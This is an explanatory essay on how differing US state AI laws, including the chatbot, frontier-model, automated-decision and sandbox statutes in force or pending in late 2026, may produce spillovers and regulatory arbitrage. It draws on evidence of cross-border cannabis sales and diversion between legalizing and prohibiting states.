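# Spillovers and Regulatory Arbitrage Between States That Regulate AI Differently: Evidence from Cannabis Legalization

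## What are spillovers and regulatory arbitrage between states?

States write most American law on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, but state legislatures have passed laws on chatbots, software that employers use and the most capable models. These laws differ from state to state, while a chatbot reaches users in every state through the same app. Cannabis has put states in a comparable position since 1996, when California legalized medical use of a drug that federal law prohibited. Experience since then at the borders between states with and without legal cannabis gives some idea of how differing AI laws may affect one another.

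New York and New Jersey are about to become such a pair. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law that bars chatbot companies from offering any of twelve "unsafe" features to users under 18 from January 1, 2027. The features include suggesting that the chatbot is human, flattering the user, and drawing on personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier (New York State Senate, 2026). Companies must check ages, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). New Jersey has no equivalent law. It is absent from the September list of states with companion-chatbot laws in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). A New Jersey bill that would treat chatbots as consumer products and make their providers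 liable for injuries was still in committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

The New York law protects a fifteen-year-old at home in Manhattan. It stops protecting her when she gets off the train in Jersey City, even though she has the same phone and account, because the law treats a conversation as taking place wholly outside New York if the user is physically outside the state.

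A spillover is an effect of one state's law, or lack of one, on people or firms in another state. For example, a chatbot company might apply the New York limits to everyone because one version of its product is easier to maintain than two. Teenagers in New Jersey would then get protections that their own legislature has not enacted. New Jersey's inaction could also weaken New York's law, if New York teenagers use the New Jersey version.

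Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how something is made, sold, classified or used so that a looser rule applies. The teenager engages in it if she stays in Manhattan and turns on a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes her phone appear to be in New Jersey. This causes access leakage, the use of an AI model or feature by people in a state whose law restricts it. If she takes the train to Jersey City instead, she may also be trying to get around the New York law, but nothing has leaked because she is using the chatbot where it is legal. The VPN trick depends on geoblocking, which means refusing or changing a service according to the user's apparent location. The New York law has detailed provisions on how a company must establish a user's age but none on how it must establish the user's location.

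Teenagers in either state end up with the effective standard, which is the rule that products and users follow in practice, whatever the local law says. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella interviewed, expects strict laws to prevail because companies "will build to the strictest standard rather than run fifty versions." When a large state's strict rule spreads because firms find it cheaper to follow it everywhere, the result is a California effect. The opposite fear is a race to the bottom, in which states loosen their rules to attract or keep business. Barnes was forecasting the consequences of a bill that has not passed, so his remark is weak evidence for a California effect, but the mechanism is plausible. A California law signed in September 2026 includes a version of it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the law as requiring companies either to determine every user's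 age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. A company that takes the second option changes the effective standard for adults, whom the legislature was not trying to protect.

### Four ways to exploit a difference in law

First, the product can move. In 2014 Nebraska and Oklahoma sued Colorado over cannabis crossing from its legal market into their territory. This is an example of diversion, the movement of legally produced cannabis into places or hands where it is illegal. The closest thing in AI is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a teenager in New York copies such a model onto a laptop, the state may have no company to fine.

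Users can also cross state lines to get a product. Oregon residents drove to Washington's cannabis stores before Oregon's own stores opened in October 2015. Hansen, Miller and Weber (2017) found in *Federalism, Partial Prohibition, and Cross-Border Sales* that sales at Washington retailers along the border fell by 36 percent when the Oregon stores opened. A chatbot user can cross state lines physically, by train, or virtually, by using a VPN.

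Firms can move too. Cannabis growers from other states set up in Oklahoma after its voters approved medical cannabis in 2018 with cheap licenses and no limit on how many could be issued. An AI developer could likewise leave California for Texas, but whether it gains anything depends on the connecting fact, which is whatever brings a firm under a state's law, such as having a user there, doing business there or being based there. New York's chatbot law applies based on the user's location, so it binds a company in Austin with users in Brooklyn as much as a company in Brooklyn.

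In the remaining case, neither buyer nor seller crosses a state line, and the seller changes the product's legal category. Producers made intoxicating products from hemp, a form of cannabis that Congress legalized in 2018 using a narrow chemical definition, and sold them in states without legal cannabis stores. Hasse (2026), in *2026 Election*, put a federal deadline on hemp five weeks away on November 3. For AI, exemptions create similar openings. Tobey and colleagues found that every companion-chatbot law they reviewed except Hawaii's exempts bots for business purposes or narrow functions, such as a limited feature of a video game. A developer might therefore present a companion as a game character. New York's new law makes this harder by exempting customer-service and research assistants only if they cannot respond on other topics.

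### Why let states differ at all

Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) gives the standard economic case for letting states set their own rules. If people in different places want different things, a central government has no cost advantage, and one place's choice doesn't affect another, then letting each place choose does at least as well as any uniform rule and usually better. Suppose New Yorkers want chatbot rules of strictness 8 on a ten-point scale and New Jerseyans want 2. A national rule of 5 leaves both three points from what they want, while separate rules give both exactly what they want. But if half of New York's users switch to the New Jersey version, average strictness in New York drops to 5. New York is then no better off than under the national rule, while New Jersey still has what it wanted. Spillovers like this violate Oates's third condition, which is the one in doubt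 for AI, and in this example the strict state bears the whole loss. In *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999), Oates added that states can serve as laboratories for untried policies, though each has a reason to wait and learn from the others' mistakes instead of experimenting itself. He also thought that theory could support either a race to the bottom or its opposite, and that there was little evidence on the size of any such race.

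### The legal ideas

State chatbot laws rest on the police power, a state's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of the people in it. A state needs no permission from Congress to use this power. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, a 2025 law review article, Rubenstein expects most AI regulation to fall comfortably within the police power.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can override a state's chatbot rules by statute. But as Rubenstein notes, the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law, so states are largely free to regulate until Congress acts.

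Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may not order a state to enforce federal law. It can make cannabis a federal crime and send federal agents after sellers, but it cannot require Colorado's police to make arrests or Colorado's legislature to keep a state ban. State and local police make nearly all marijuana arrests, so a state that repeals its own ban removes most enforcement without changing federal law.

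Together, the two rules leave state AI laws more vulnerable to Congress than cannabis legalization is. Congress can pass a law overriding the restrictions that states put on private firms when they regulate chatbots, but it cannot make a state restore the restrictions on private people that it lifted when it legalized cannabis.

Courts can strike down some state laws even when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and judges have inferred from it that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state business or unduly burden interstate trade. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law that tried to govern how a California company talks to users in Ohio would be open to challenge under it. That is probably why New York's law excludes anyone physically outside the state. The exclusion makes the law easier to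 defend in court, but it also means the law doesn't cover the teenager in Jersey City.

### Cannabis law since 1970

For decades, marijuana was illegal under federal law and in every state, as Larkin recounts in *Reflexive Federalism*. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 placed it in Schedule I alongside heroin, a category for drugs with "no currently accepted medical use and a high potential for abuse" (quoted in UNLV's *National Cannabis Report 2026*). California broke with the other states in 1996, when its voters approved Proposition 215, which allowed people to grow, sell and use cannabis for medical purposes. By late 2020, thirty-six states and the District of Columbia had medical laws. Congress left the federal ban in place, but since 2014 it has regularly attached a rider to its spending bills that forbids the Justice Department to use the money to stop states from carrying out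 medical programs. This is a form of non-enforcement, a government's choice not to apply a law that remains on the books. The rider covers only medical programs, and people can still go to federal prison for distributing cannabis.

Adult-use legalization, which lets any adult buy or possess cannabis without a medical reason, began with votes in Colorado and Washington in 2012. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia now allow it, according to *Where is marijuana legal?* (Castro 2026), though Virginia has no retail market yet and Congress has kept the District from setting one up. Voters have so far declined to repeal it. In November 2026 Massachusetts rejected a measure that would have ended adult-use sales there (Law360, *Mass., Idaho Voters Defeat Anti-Cannabis Ballot Measures*). Pennsylvania, which already has legal sales in most of the states around it, may legalize in 2027. In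 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved marijuana sold under state medical licenses to the less restrictive Schedule III and sent the question of all other marijuana to a hearing. In June the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the wider rescheduling process as ongoing and noted that the federal government has generally not interfered with state legalization.

### What makes cannabis a useful comparison

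Cannabis legalization has a long record, much of it consisting of measurements. Hansen and colleagues had administrative data on every legal sale in Washington State and knew when the neighboring market opened, so they could see the border effect start to shrink. No public data set tracks chatbot use by state in that detail. Cannabis also shows how firms, states and federal officials behave when state and federal policy conflict for decades. Such a conflict is now an issue for AI too, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate it, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). However, states allowed cannabis despite a federal ban, whereas they are restricting AI, which the federal government would mostly prefer to leave alone.

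Cannabis is a physical good, while AI is mostly a remote service. Carrying cannabis over a border takes time and fuel and brings some risk of arrest, so a legal store matters most to people who live near it. A VPN costs the same few dollars whether it points to New Jersey or to Wyoming, so a New York teenager can use one to connect through a distant state without a chatbot law as easily as through a neighboring one. Findings about border counties therefore need adjustment before they are applied to AI. AI sellers also have more control than cannabis stores, which can't control their product after a customer leaves with it. A chatbot company handles every message and can change or cut off the service in the middle of a conversation, provided it knows where the user is and cares. Open-weight models are the exception, because the developer loses that control once someone downloads one, and unlike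 cannabis the file can be copied for free.

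## How do state AI laws differ in December 2026?

New York's chatbot law regulates one use of AI. Other state laws regulate companies that train models, regardless of how the models are used, and a few loosen existing rules for AI firms or make new ones harder to adopt. Many of the most demanding provisions have not taken effect. As of December 5, 2026, California's law on the most capable models, its 2025 chatbot law, and Texas's general AI act are in force. On January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will begin to regulate the most capable models, Colorado will begin to regulate automated decisions, and New York's chatbot law will take effect. Comparisons between these states currently rest mostly on the text of their laws because there has been little enforcement.

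### How many laws there are

Counts of state AI laws vary with what they include. The National Conference of State Legislatures, the legislatures' own association, counted around 100 AI measures adopted or enacted in 38 states in 2025. Its count covers almost anything a legislature does about AI, including rules for the state's own agencies. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies technology policy, tracked 210 bills in 42 states that year, of which about 20 passed. It tracked only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI, so its count is the better guide to spillovers. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

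The total number of state AI laws for 2026 is not final yet, because New York's governor signs bills until the end of December and New Jersey's legislature is still in session. Counts by subject are more certain. Tobey and colleagues found twelve state laws on companion chatbots by September, and in July Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier AI developers.

### Frontier developers

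A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and state laws identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 53 was the first of these laws, and it was a narrower version of a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025).

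Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and she signed the new version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). She had objected that the original imposed broad obligations without enough detail. The rewrite brought New York's law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which builds on both states' laws, on July 6, 2026.

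The California, New York and Illinois statutes share their definitions nearly word for word. The California act, as archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has the same two thresholds as the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A model is "frontier" if its training, including the developer's later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

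Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, with details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if the harm would come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury or contributes to a catastrophe.

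Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk for a model or lets officials block a release. The state can fine a company for breaking the framework it wrote, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

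Only large developers can be fined under the three acts. A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under any of the acts if it doesn't. The revenue threshold therefore matters more than the computing threshold, and firms have a reason to keep their revenue below it.

#### Where the three laws part

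Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue.

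New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the state's cost of running the program. Developers must renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. A developer that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, which is a small amount for a firm of that size unless other penalties apply.

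Only Illinois requires audits. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents under security restrictions such as a ban on copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. In Capitol News Illinois, Dougherty (2026) calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in the country. Illinois's duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028, a year after the rest of the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

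The laws could diverge further without new legislation. New York's program is in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and a new office there may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions, but any change would require the legislature to act.

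A developer also gets no credit in one state for complying in another. Each act lets officials accept a federal standard in place of some or all of its state's requirements, but none has a similar provision for another state's law. Illinois will accept only a federal standard that comes with comparable independent audits. A company can post one framework on its website for all three states, so the extra work lies in the filings, the deadlines and the audit. California and Illinois also limit how far their own cities can differ. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, and California overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

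#### Who falls under them

SB 53 regulates frontier developers without saying where they must be or what they must do in California. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the state will probably apply the act to firms that sell AI products in California, as it does with other business laws. That is a fairly safe prediction, but it depends on how officials and courts interpret the act.

New York's act explicitly applies only to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ..." Deploying a model means making it available to someone else to use, modify or copy, so a company in Austin that offers its model to a customer in Buffalo has deployed it partly in New York. The wording covers models rather than companies, and "operating" could reach further than "deployed." If a hospital in Syracuse downloads an open-weight model from a third party and runs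 it, then on a literal reading the model is operating in New York and its developer has duties there, even if the developer never offered it in the state. It is doubtful that a court would accept that reading for a company with no other tie to New York.

Illinois uses nearly the same phrase, but only for the disclosure statement. Its sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports have no territorial limit of their own.

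A developer could escape New York's law for a released model by keeping the model out of New York. Doing so in California, New York and Illinois would be expensive. Lawmakers promoting the Illinois bill estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, Dougherty reports. The estimate has no published method, but even if the true share is half that, a developer would have to turn away many customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

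The location of the laboratory does matter for unreleased models. All three laws address risks from models that a company uses only internally, and large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. But New York's act does not apply to a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas, because that model is not developed, deployed or operating in New York.

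### Automated decisions

Colorado and Texas regulate AI that many more firms use, and their approaches have little in common. Colorado's SB 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI act (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law covers software that materially influences decisions about a person's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. Its duties apply to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

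Suppose a landlord in Denver uses software that scores rental applications. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the landlord must tell applicants about the software before using it. If the score contributes to a rejection, the landlord has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable." The software's developer must give the landlord documents describing its intended uses, known limits and the categories of data used in training. Neither the landlord nor the developer has to prove that the software is accurate or fair, although existing discrimination law applies to both.

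The act's definitions leave room for regulatory arbitrage by reclassification. The act covers software that ranks or scores applications if the result influences the decision, but exempts software that only summarizes them for a human reader. A vendor could replace the score with a paragraph of praise or doubt about each applicant, though the attorney general might argue that the paragraph is a recommendation, which the act also covers. General-purpose chatbots are exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for these decisions and their terms of use forbid it. An employer who sets up a chatbot to rank candidates loses the exemption.

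The act applies to a person or firm "doing business in Colorado." It protects Colorado residents and anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is at stake. A Dallas resident who applies for a job in Denver has rights under it, as does a Denver resident who applies for a job in Dallas if the employer also does business in Colorado.

Colorado's law mostly exempts hospitals and other organizations covered by federal health-privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Unusually, though, a health-care provider gets the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. An online clinic in Utah with patients in Colorado has to follow rules that a clinic in Denver can mostly ignore. A provider that moved out of Colorado but kept its patients there would face stricter rules than before. Because the condition treats out-of-state providers worse, it is an obvious target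 for a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's new duties. Until 2030, the state must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. With so little funding, the act's effect may depend more on how many companies comply voluntarily than on what the statute requires.

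Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 1, 2026, puts few affirmative duties on private companies. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. An unequal outcome is not enough by itself to prove discriminatory intent. A Texas landlord who uses the same scoring software on Texas applicants owes them no notice or explanation under the act. If the software rejects Black applicants more often and nobody intended that, the landlord hasn't violated TRAIGA, although federal housing law may still apply.

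TRAIGA nonetheless covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. The attorney general enforces it and must allow 60 days to fix a violation. Fines for violations that can't be fixed range from $80,000 to $200,000 each. The strict state's law and the lenient state's law therefore have similarly broad coverage, and a company with customers in both states is subject to both laws wherever it has its headquarters.

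### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs by responding like a person over repeated conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

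New York's 2026 law goes further, barring certain features and requiring age checks. SB 243's protections for minors apply only if the company knows the user is a minor, so a company that knew less had fewer duties. The California law of September 2026 that Eichen and Leong describe removes much of the advantage of not knowing.

California and New York also differ in who enforces their laws. In California, a user injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law. Private lawsuits don't depend on a state's budget, so California's law may affect company behavior more than its modest requirements suggest.

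California's SB 243 and New York's law both depend on where the user is. SB 243 applies to whoever makes a companion chatbot available to "a user in the state," and a user can get around either law by crossing the border or using a VPN. Illinois's separate limits on AI therapy raise the same difficulty.

### Sandboxes and the right to compute

Some states offer AI companies regulatory sandboxes, programs that suspend or soften some requirements while a company tests a product under supervision. In 2024, Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can sign agreements with individual companies, giving them reduced fines or time to fix violations during a trial. The state has used this approach to let AI systems handle some prescriptions.

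TRAIGA set up a sandbox in Texas that lets an approved company test an AI system for up to 36 months. During that time, the attorney general can't pursue the company for violating a rule that the program has waived. The program can't waive TRAIGA's own prohibitions, such as the ban on building a system meant to encourage suicide.

Montana took a different approach in April 2025 with the first "right to compute" law. It requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts use a similar test for laws that burden fundamental rights. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, has adopted a version. The Montana law is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or pass an AI law that overrides it. It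 will probably constrain cities, counties and state agencies the most.

These laws have less effect outside their own state than restrictions do. New York can fine a Utah company over a chatbot that teenagers in Brooklyn use, but Utah can't excuse the company from New York's law. A Utah agreement covers only Utah's rules, and Montana's act limits only governments in Montana. To benefit, a company has to do the relevant work in the state, whether that is treating patients in Utah, testing in Texas, or putting its computers in Montana.

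### What moving an office would change

A large frontier developer that moves from San Francisco to Austin and keeps selling the same chatbot nationwide still has users in California, New York and Illinois, so it still has to publish a framework and report incidents. If it sells hiring software in Colorado, it is still doing business there. Texas's act covered it before the move, because Texans were already using its product.

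The move might weaken protections for its staff. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. But those provisions are in California's Labor Code, which courts generally apply to work done in California. A safety researcher who moves to Austin with the company could lose that right to sue, and TRAIGA offers no replacement. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's RAISE Act has none.

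So companies can arbitrage between states mostly by choosing how to classify a product, which states to serve, and where to keep unreleased models and the people who work on them.

| Law | Target | Connecting fact | Main duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | None stated; probably selling AI in California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general |
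| New York RAISE Act (January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Attorney general and financial services department |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 1, 2027; framework and audits 2028) | Frontier developers | For the disclosure statement, developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in Illinois | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general and emergency management agency |
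| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 1, 2027) | Developers and users of decision software | Doing business in Colorado | Notice, explanation and human review | Attorney general |
| Texas TRAIGA (in force) | Developers and users of AI | Business in Texas, product used by Texans, or AI developed or deployed there | No AI intended to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 (in force) | Companion chatbots | User in California | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; respond to suicidal users; protect known minors | Injured users, by lawsuit |
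| New York chatbot law (January 1, 2027) | Chatbots used by minors | User physically in New York | Check ages; withhold twelve features from minors | Attorney general |
| Utah agreements (in force) | Companies testing AI | Activity under Utah law | Follow the terms of the agreement | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Texas sandbox (in force) | Companies testing AI | Activity under Texas law | Test within the approved terms | Department of Information Resources |
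| Montana right to compute (in force) | State and local government | Government restriction in Montana | Justify limits on private computing | Courts |

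## How much cannabis crossed state lines?

Washington's border sales fell when Oregon's stores opened, and the size of the drop shows roughly how much cannabis Oregonians had been buying in Washington. But Washington's records cover only store sales. Licensed growers also sold cannabis illegally into other states, perhaps in far larger amounts, and there is no reliable figure for those sales.

### The Oregon border in 2015

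Washington's first licensed stores opened in July 2014. Oregon voters legalized adult use that November, but stores there were not expected to open before late 2016. In late July 2015, Oregon's governor signed a bill that let about 400 existing medical dispensaries sell to any adult from October 1. This gave Washington's border stores sudden competition, and the timing was unrelated to conditions in Washington.

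Hansen and colleagues used this accident to measure cross-border shopping. Washington required growers, processors and stores to record all their cannabis in a tracking system, partly because the Justice Department's 2013 Cole memo expected legalizing states to keep cannabis from reaching other states. The system recorded the weight, type and price of each purchase but not where the buyer lived, so the researchers needed the opening of Oregon's market to distinguish Oregonians' purchases from those of locals.

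Their method, differences-in-discontinuities, has four steps:

1. Add up weekly sales in the Washington counties along the Oregon border and, separately, in the interior of the state.
2. For the border counties, fit one straight line to the eight weeks before October 1 and another to the weeks from then on. The gap between the lines at October 1 is the sudden change. Comparing simple averages would mislead, because Washington's young market was growing all the time.
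3. Do the same for the interior. A gap there would point to something that affected the whole state that week, such as a new regulation.
4. Subtract the interior's gap from the border's gap.

The gap in the weight of cannabis flower sold, measured in natural logarithms, was −0.38 at the border and −0.02 in the interior, which leaves −0.36 as the effect of Oregon's opening. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a 36 percent fall, but a change of −0.36 in logarithms is a fall of 30 percent, since 1 − e^(−0.36) ≈ 0.30. The raw totals give a result closer to 36 percent. Border stores sold 530 kilograms in August and September and 385 in October and November, while interior sales rose 14 percent. If border sales had grown as fast as interior sales, they would have reached 606 kilograms. Actual sales were 36.5 percent lower.

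The method assumes that nothing else affected sales only in the Oregon border counties that week. Flower sales along Washington's borders with Idaho and Canada, where no law had changed, showed no clear drop. When the researchers left out the first week, in case Oregonians took time to switch, the estimate rose to 41 percent.

Purchases of a gram or less barely changed at the border, but the weight sold in purchases of more than six grams fell by 58 percent. These large purchases averaged about 12 grams statewide, which would last the typical user in a survey at a Washington university about a month and a half. Oregonians had apparently been stocking up and taking the cannabis home, which counts as diversion even though each person carried less than half an ounce.

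### Out-of-state buyers' share of the market

Idaho never opened stores, so the researchers could not repeat the experiment there and instead used Google reviews of stores near the border. For each store, they took the ten most recent reviewers who had posted at least five reviews and assumed that each lived wherever most of their reviews were. About 38 percent of reviewers of stores on Washington's Idaho border came from outside Washington.

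Hansen and colleagues combined the two methods and estimated that out-of-state shoppers bought between 8.1 and 11.5 percent of the cannabis sold in Washington in the two months before Oregon's stores opened. The low figure counts only the Oregonians who stopped coming in October and the reviewers from Idaho. The high figure adds Oregonians who still shopped in Washington afterward and visitors from everywhere else. Using 30 percent instead of 36 for the Oregon border would lower both figures by just over half a percentage point.

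The share over a longer period is smaller because many Oregonians stopped coming to Washington. The state collected $923 million in cannabis excise tax from July 2014 to June 2018, of which out-of-state shoppers paid an estimated $43.6 million to $74.8 million, or 4.7 to 8.1 percent. A later estimate from the Midwest is similar. Wisconsin's Legislative Fiscal Bureau estimated that Wisconsin residents accounted for 7.8 percent of Illinois cannabis sales in 2022, or about $120 million of nearly $1.6 billion, according to MJBizDaily's *Border sales a boost for most marijuana retailers across US* (2023).

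### What a ban does beside a legal market

For a state that bans cannabis, the more useful number is how often its own residents shop next door. Hansen and colleagues compared each state's share of store reviews with its share of the population within a 90-minute drive of the stores. If half of that population lived in the state with the ban and wrote a third of the reviews, they would be visiting at half the rate of locals, who wrote the other two thirds.

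| Stores in | Customers from | Law where the customers lived | Visits as a share of the local rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Oregon, before October 2015 | Medical sales and home growing | 18% |
| Washington | Idaho | Complete ban | 73% |
| Oregon | Idaho | Complete ban | 53% |
| Massachusetts | Surrounding states | No adult-use sales, strict medical programs | 44% |

If these rates are right, Idaho's ban deterred people near the border much as a long drive would, cutting their visits to legal stores by a quarter to a half compared with people who lived beside those stores. Hansen and colleagues call this de facto legalization, because the neighboring state's decision had largely replaced Idaho's for these residents. The figures leave out Idahoans who lived farther away, for whom the ban may have mattered much more.

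However, Google reviewers are an unrepresentative sample. Someone from Idaho might not want to leave a public record of buying cannabis, and someone who drives an hour probably buys more per trip. Both would make the true rates of access higher than estimated. But people may be more likely to review a store they visit on a trip than one they pass every week, which would make the true rates lower.

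A recent survey also suggests that cannabis users get around state bans. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Consumers Transition Between Illicit and Legal Cannabis Markets*, asked 578 users three times between June 2024 and August 2025 what share of their cannabis came from legal sources. Their regression results imply an average of about 52 percent in states that allowed neither medical nor adult-use cannabis, compared with 86 percent where adult use was already legal. The states with bans had no licensed stores, so users there must have bought in other states or counted hemp products, some of them sold by mail, as legal cannabis. Only about 36 respondents lived in those states, so the 52 percent figure is a rough estimate.

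### The race to legalize

Hansen and colleagues think cross-border shopping could start a "race to legalize." The first state to open stores collects tax from its neighbors' residents. A neighbor that keeps its ban loses that revenue and still pays for police and courts, while getting little protection near the border. It can recover the money by legalizing, which puts the same pressure on the next state. By June 2018, Idahoans had paid an estimated $43.8 million in Washington cannabis taxes and $9.2 million in Oregon's, so Idaho gave up at least $53 million by keeping its ban.

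Twenty-four states have legalized adult use, but Idaho still has not, so the money alone was not enough there. The states around Massachusetts fit the theory better. None had legal adult-use sales when Hansen and colleagues collected their reviews, and all but New Hampshire do now. But public opinion was also moving toward legalization, which could have led these states to legalize even without cross-border shopping.

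Towns in eastern Oregon provide better evidence. Many voted against legalization and banned stores, then changed their minds after seeing how much neighboring towns earned from Idahoans. For a time, Huntington, a town of 440 people, had the only stores in the area, and sales per resident in its county were more than eight times those in the Portland area. Ontario, which has about 11,000 people and is closer to Boise, allowed stores later.

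The theory does not carry over well to AI. Washington profited from Idahoans who crossed the border to buy cannabis, but New Jersey collects almost nothing when a teenager in Manhattan uses a VPN to appear to be in Newark. States do compete for AI companies' offices and data centers, but whether most state AI laws apply depends on where the users are, so a state can win those offices and data centers without attracting any users from its neighbors.

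### What happened to arrests

Arrests for cannabis possession rose sharply in counties bordering Colorado and Washington after those states legalized recreational cannabis, which is consistent with shoppers carrying it home. Hao and Cowan (2020), in *The Cross-Border Spillover Effects of Recreational Marijuana Legalization*, compared these counties with others in the same neighboring states. The whole increase in arrests was among adults. Reported cannabis use also rose in the neighboring states.

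Hansen and colleagues object that the arrests rose before any store had opened. Possession became legal in Colorado and Washington in December 2012, but Colorado's adult-use stores opened in January 2014 and Washington's that July. Idaho's drug arrest rate rose 9.2 percent from 2012 to 2013, while the national rate fell 4 percent. Police who expected more cannabis may have searched more cars. But Coloradans could legally grow up to six plants at home from the end of 2012, and some of that cannabis may have crossed state lines before the stores opened. Hao and Cowan report mixed results on what caused the increase.

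In their suit against Colorado, Nebraska and Oklahoma complained of the burden on their police. But in a federally funded study, *Measuring the Criminal Justice System Impacts of Marijuana Legalization and Decriminalization*, Farley and Orchowsky (2019) sought arrest and court records from eleven states and concluded that legalization had no noticeable impact on neighboring states.

Their evidence can't support much confidence in that conclusion. Only seven states supplied data. The Nebraska figures end in 2013, just before Colorado's first adult-use store opened, and the Kansas figures end six months after it. Only one Oklahoma county borders Colorado, and it had too few arrests to analyze.

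The Nebraska arrest data are also noisy. From 2012 to 2013, possession arrest rates rose in four of the ten counties bordering Colorado, fell in four and stayed the same in two. In Deuel County, which has fewer than 2,000 residents, the rate had already jumped from 5.7 per 1,000 people in 2011 to 37.6 in 2012, though Colorado did not vote to legalize until November 2012. A change in local policing is the most likely explanation.

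More recent reporting by the magazine Filter also suggests little change. Arrest rates in Kansas seem to have stayed level or fallen slightly since Missouri legalized in 2022, though Kansas police agencies don't all keep records the same way. Arrests also depend on how hard police look, so a flat rate could mean that little cannabis crossed the border or that officers had stopped looking hard for it.

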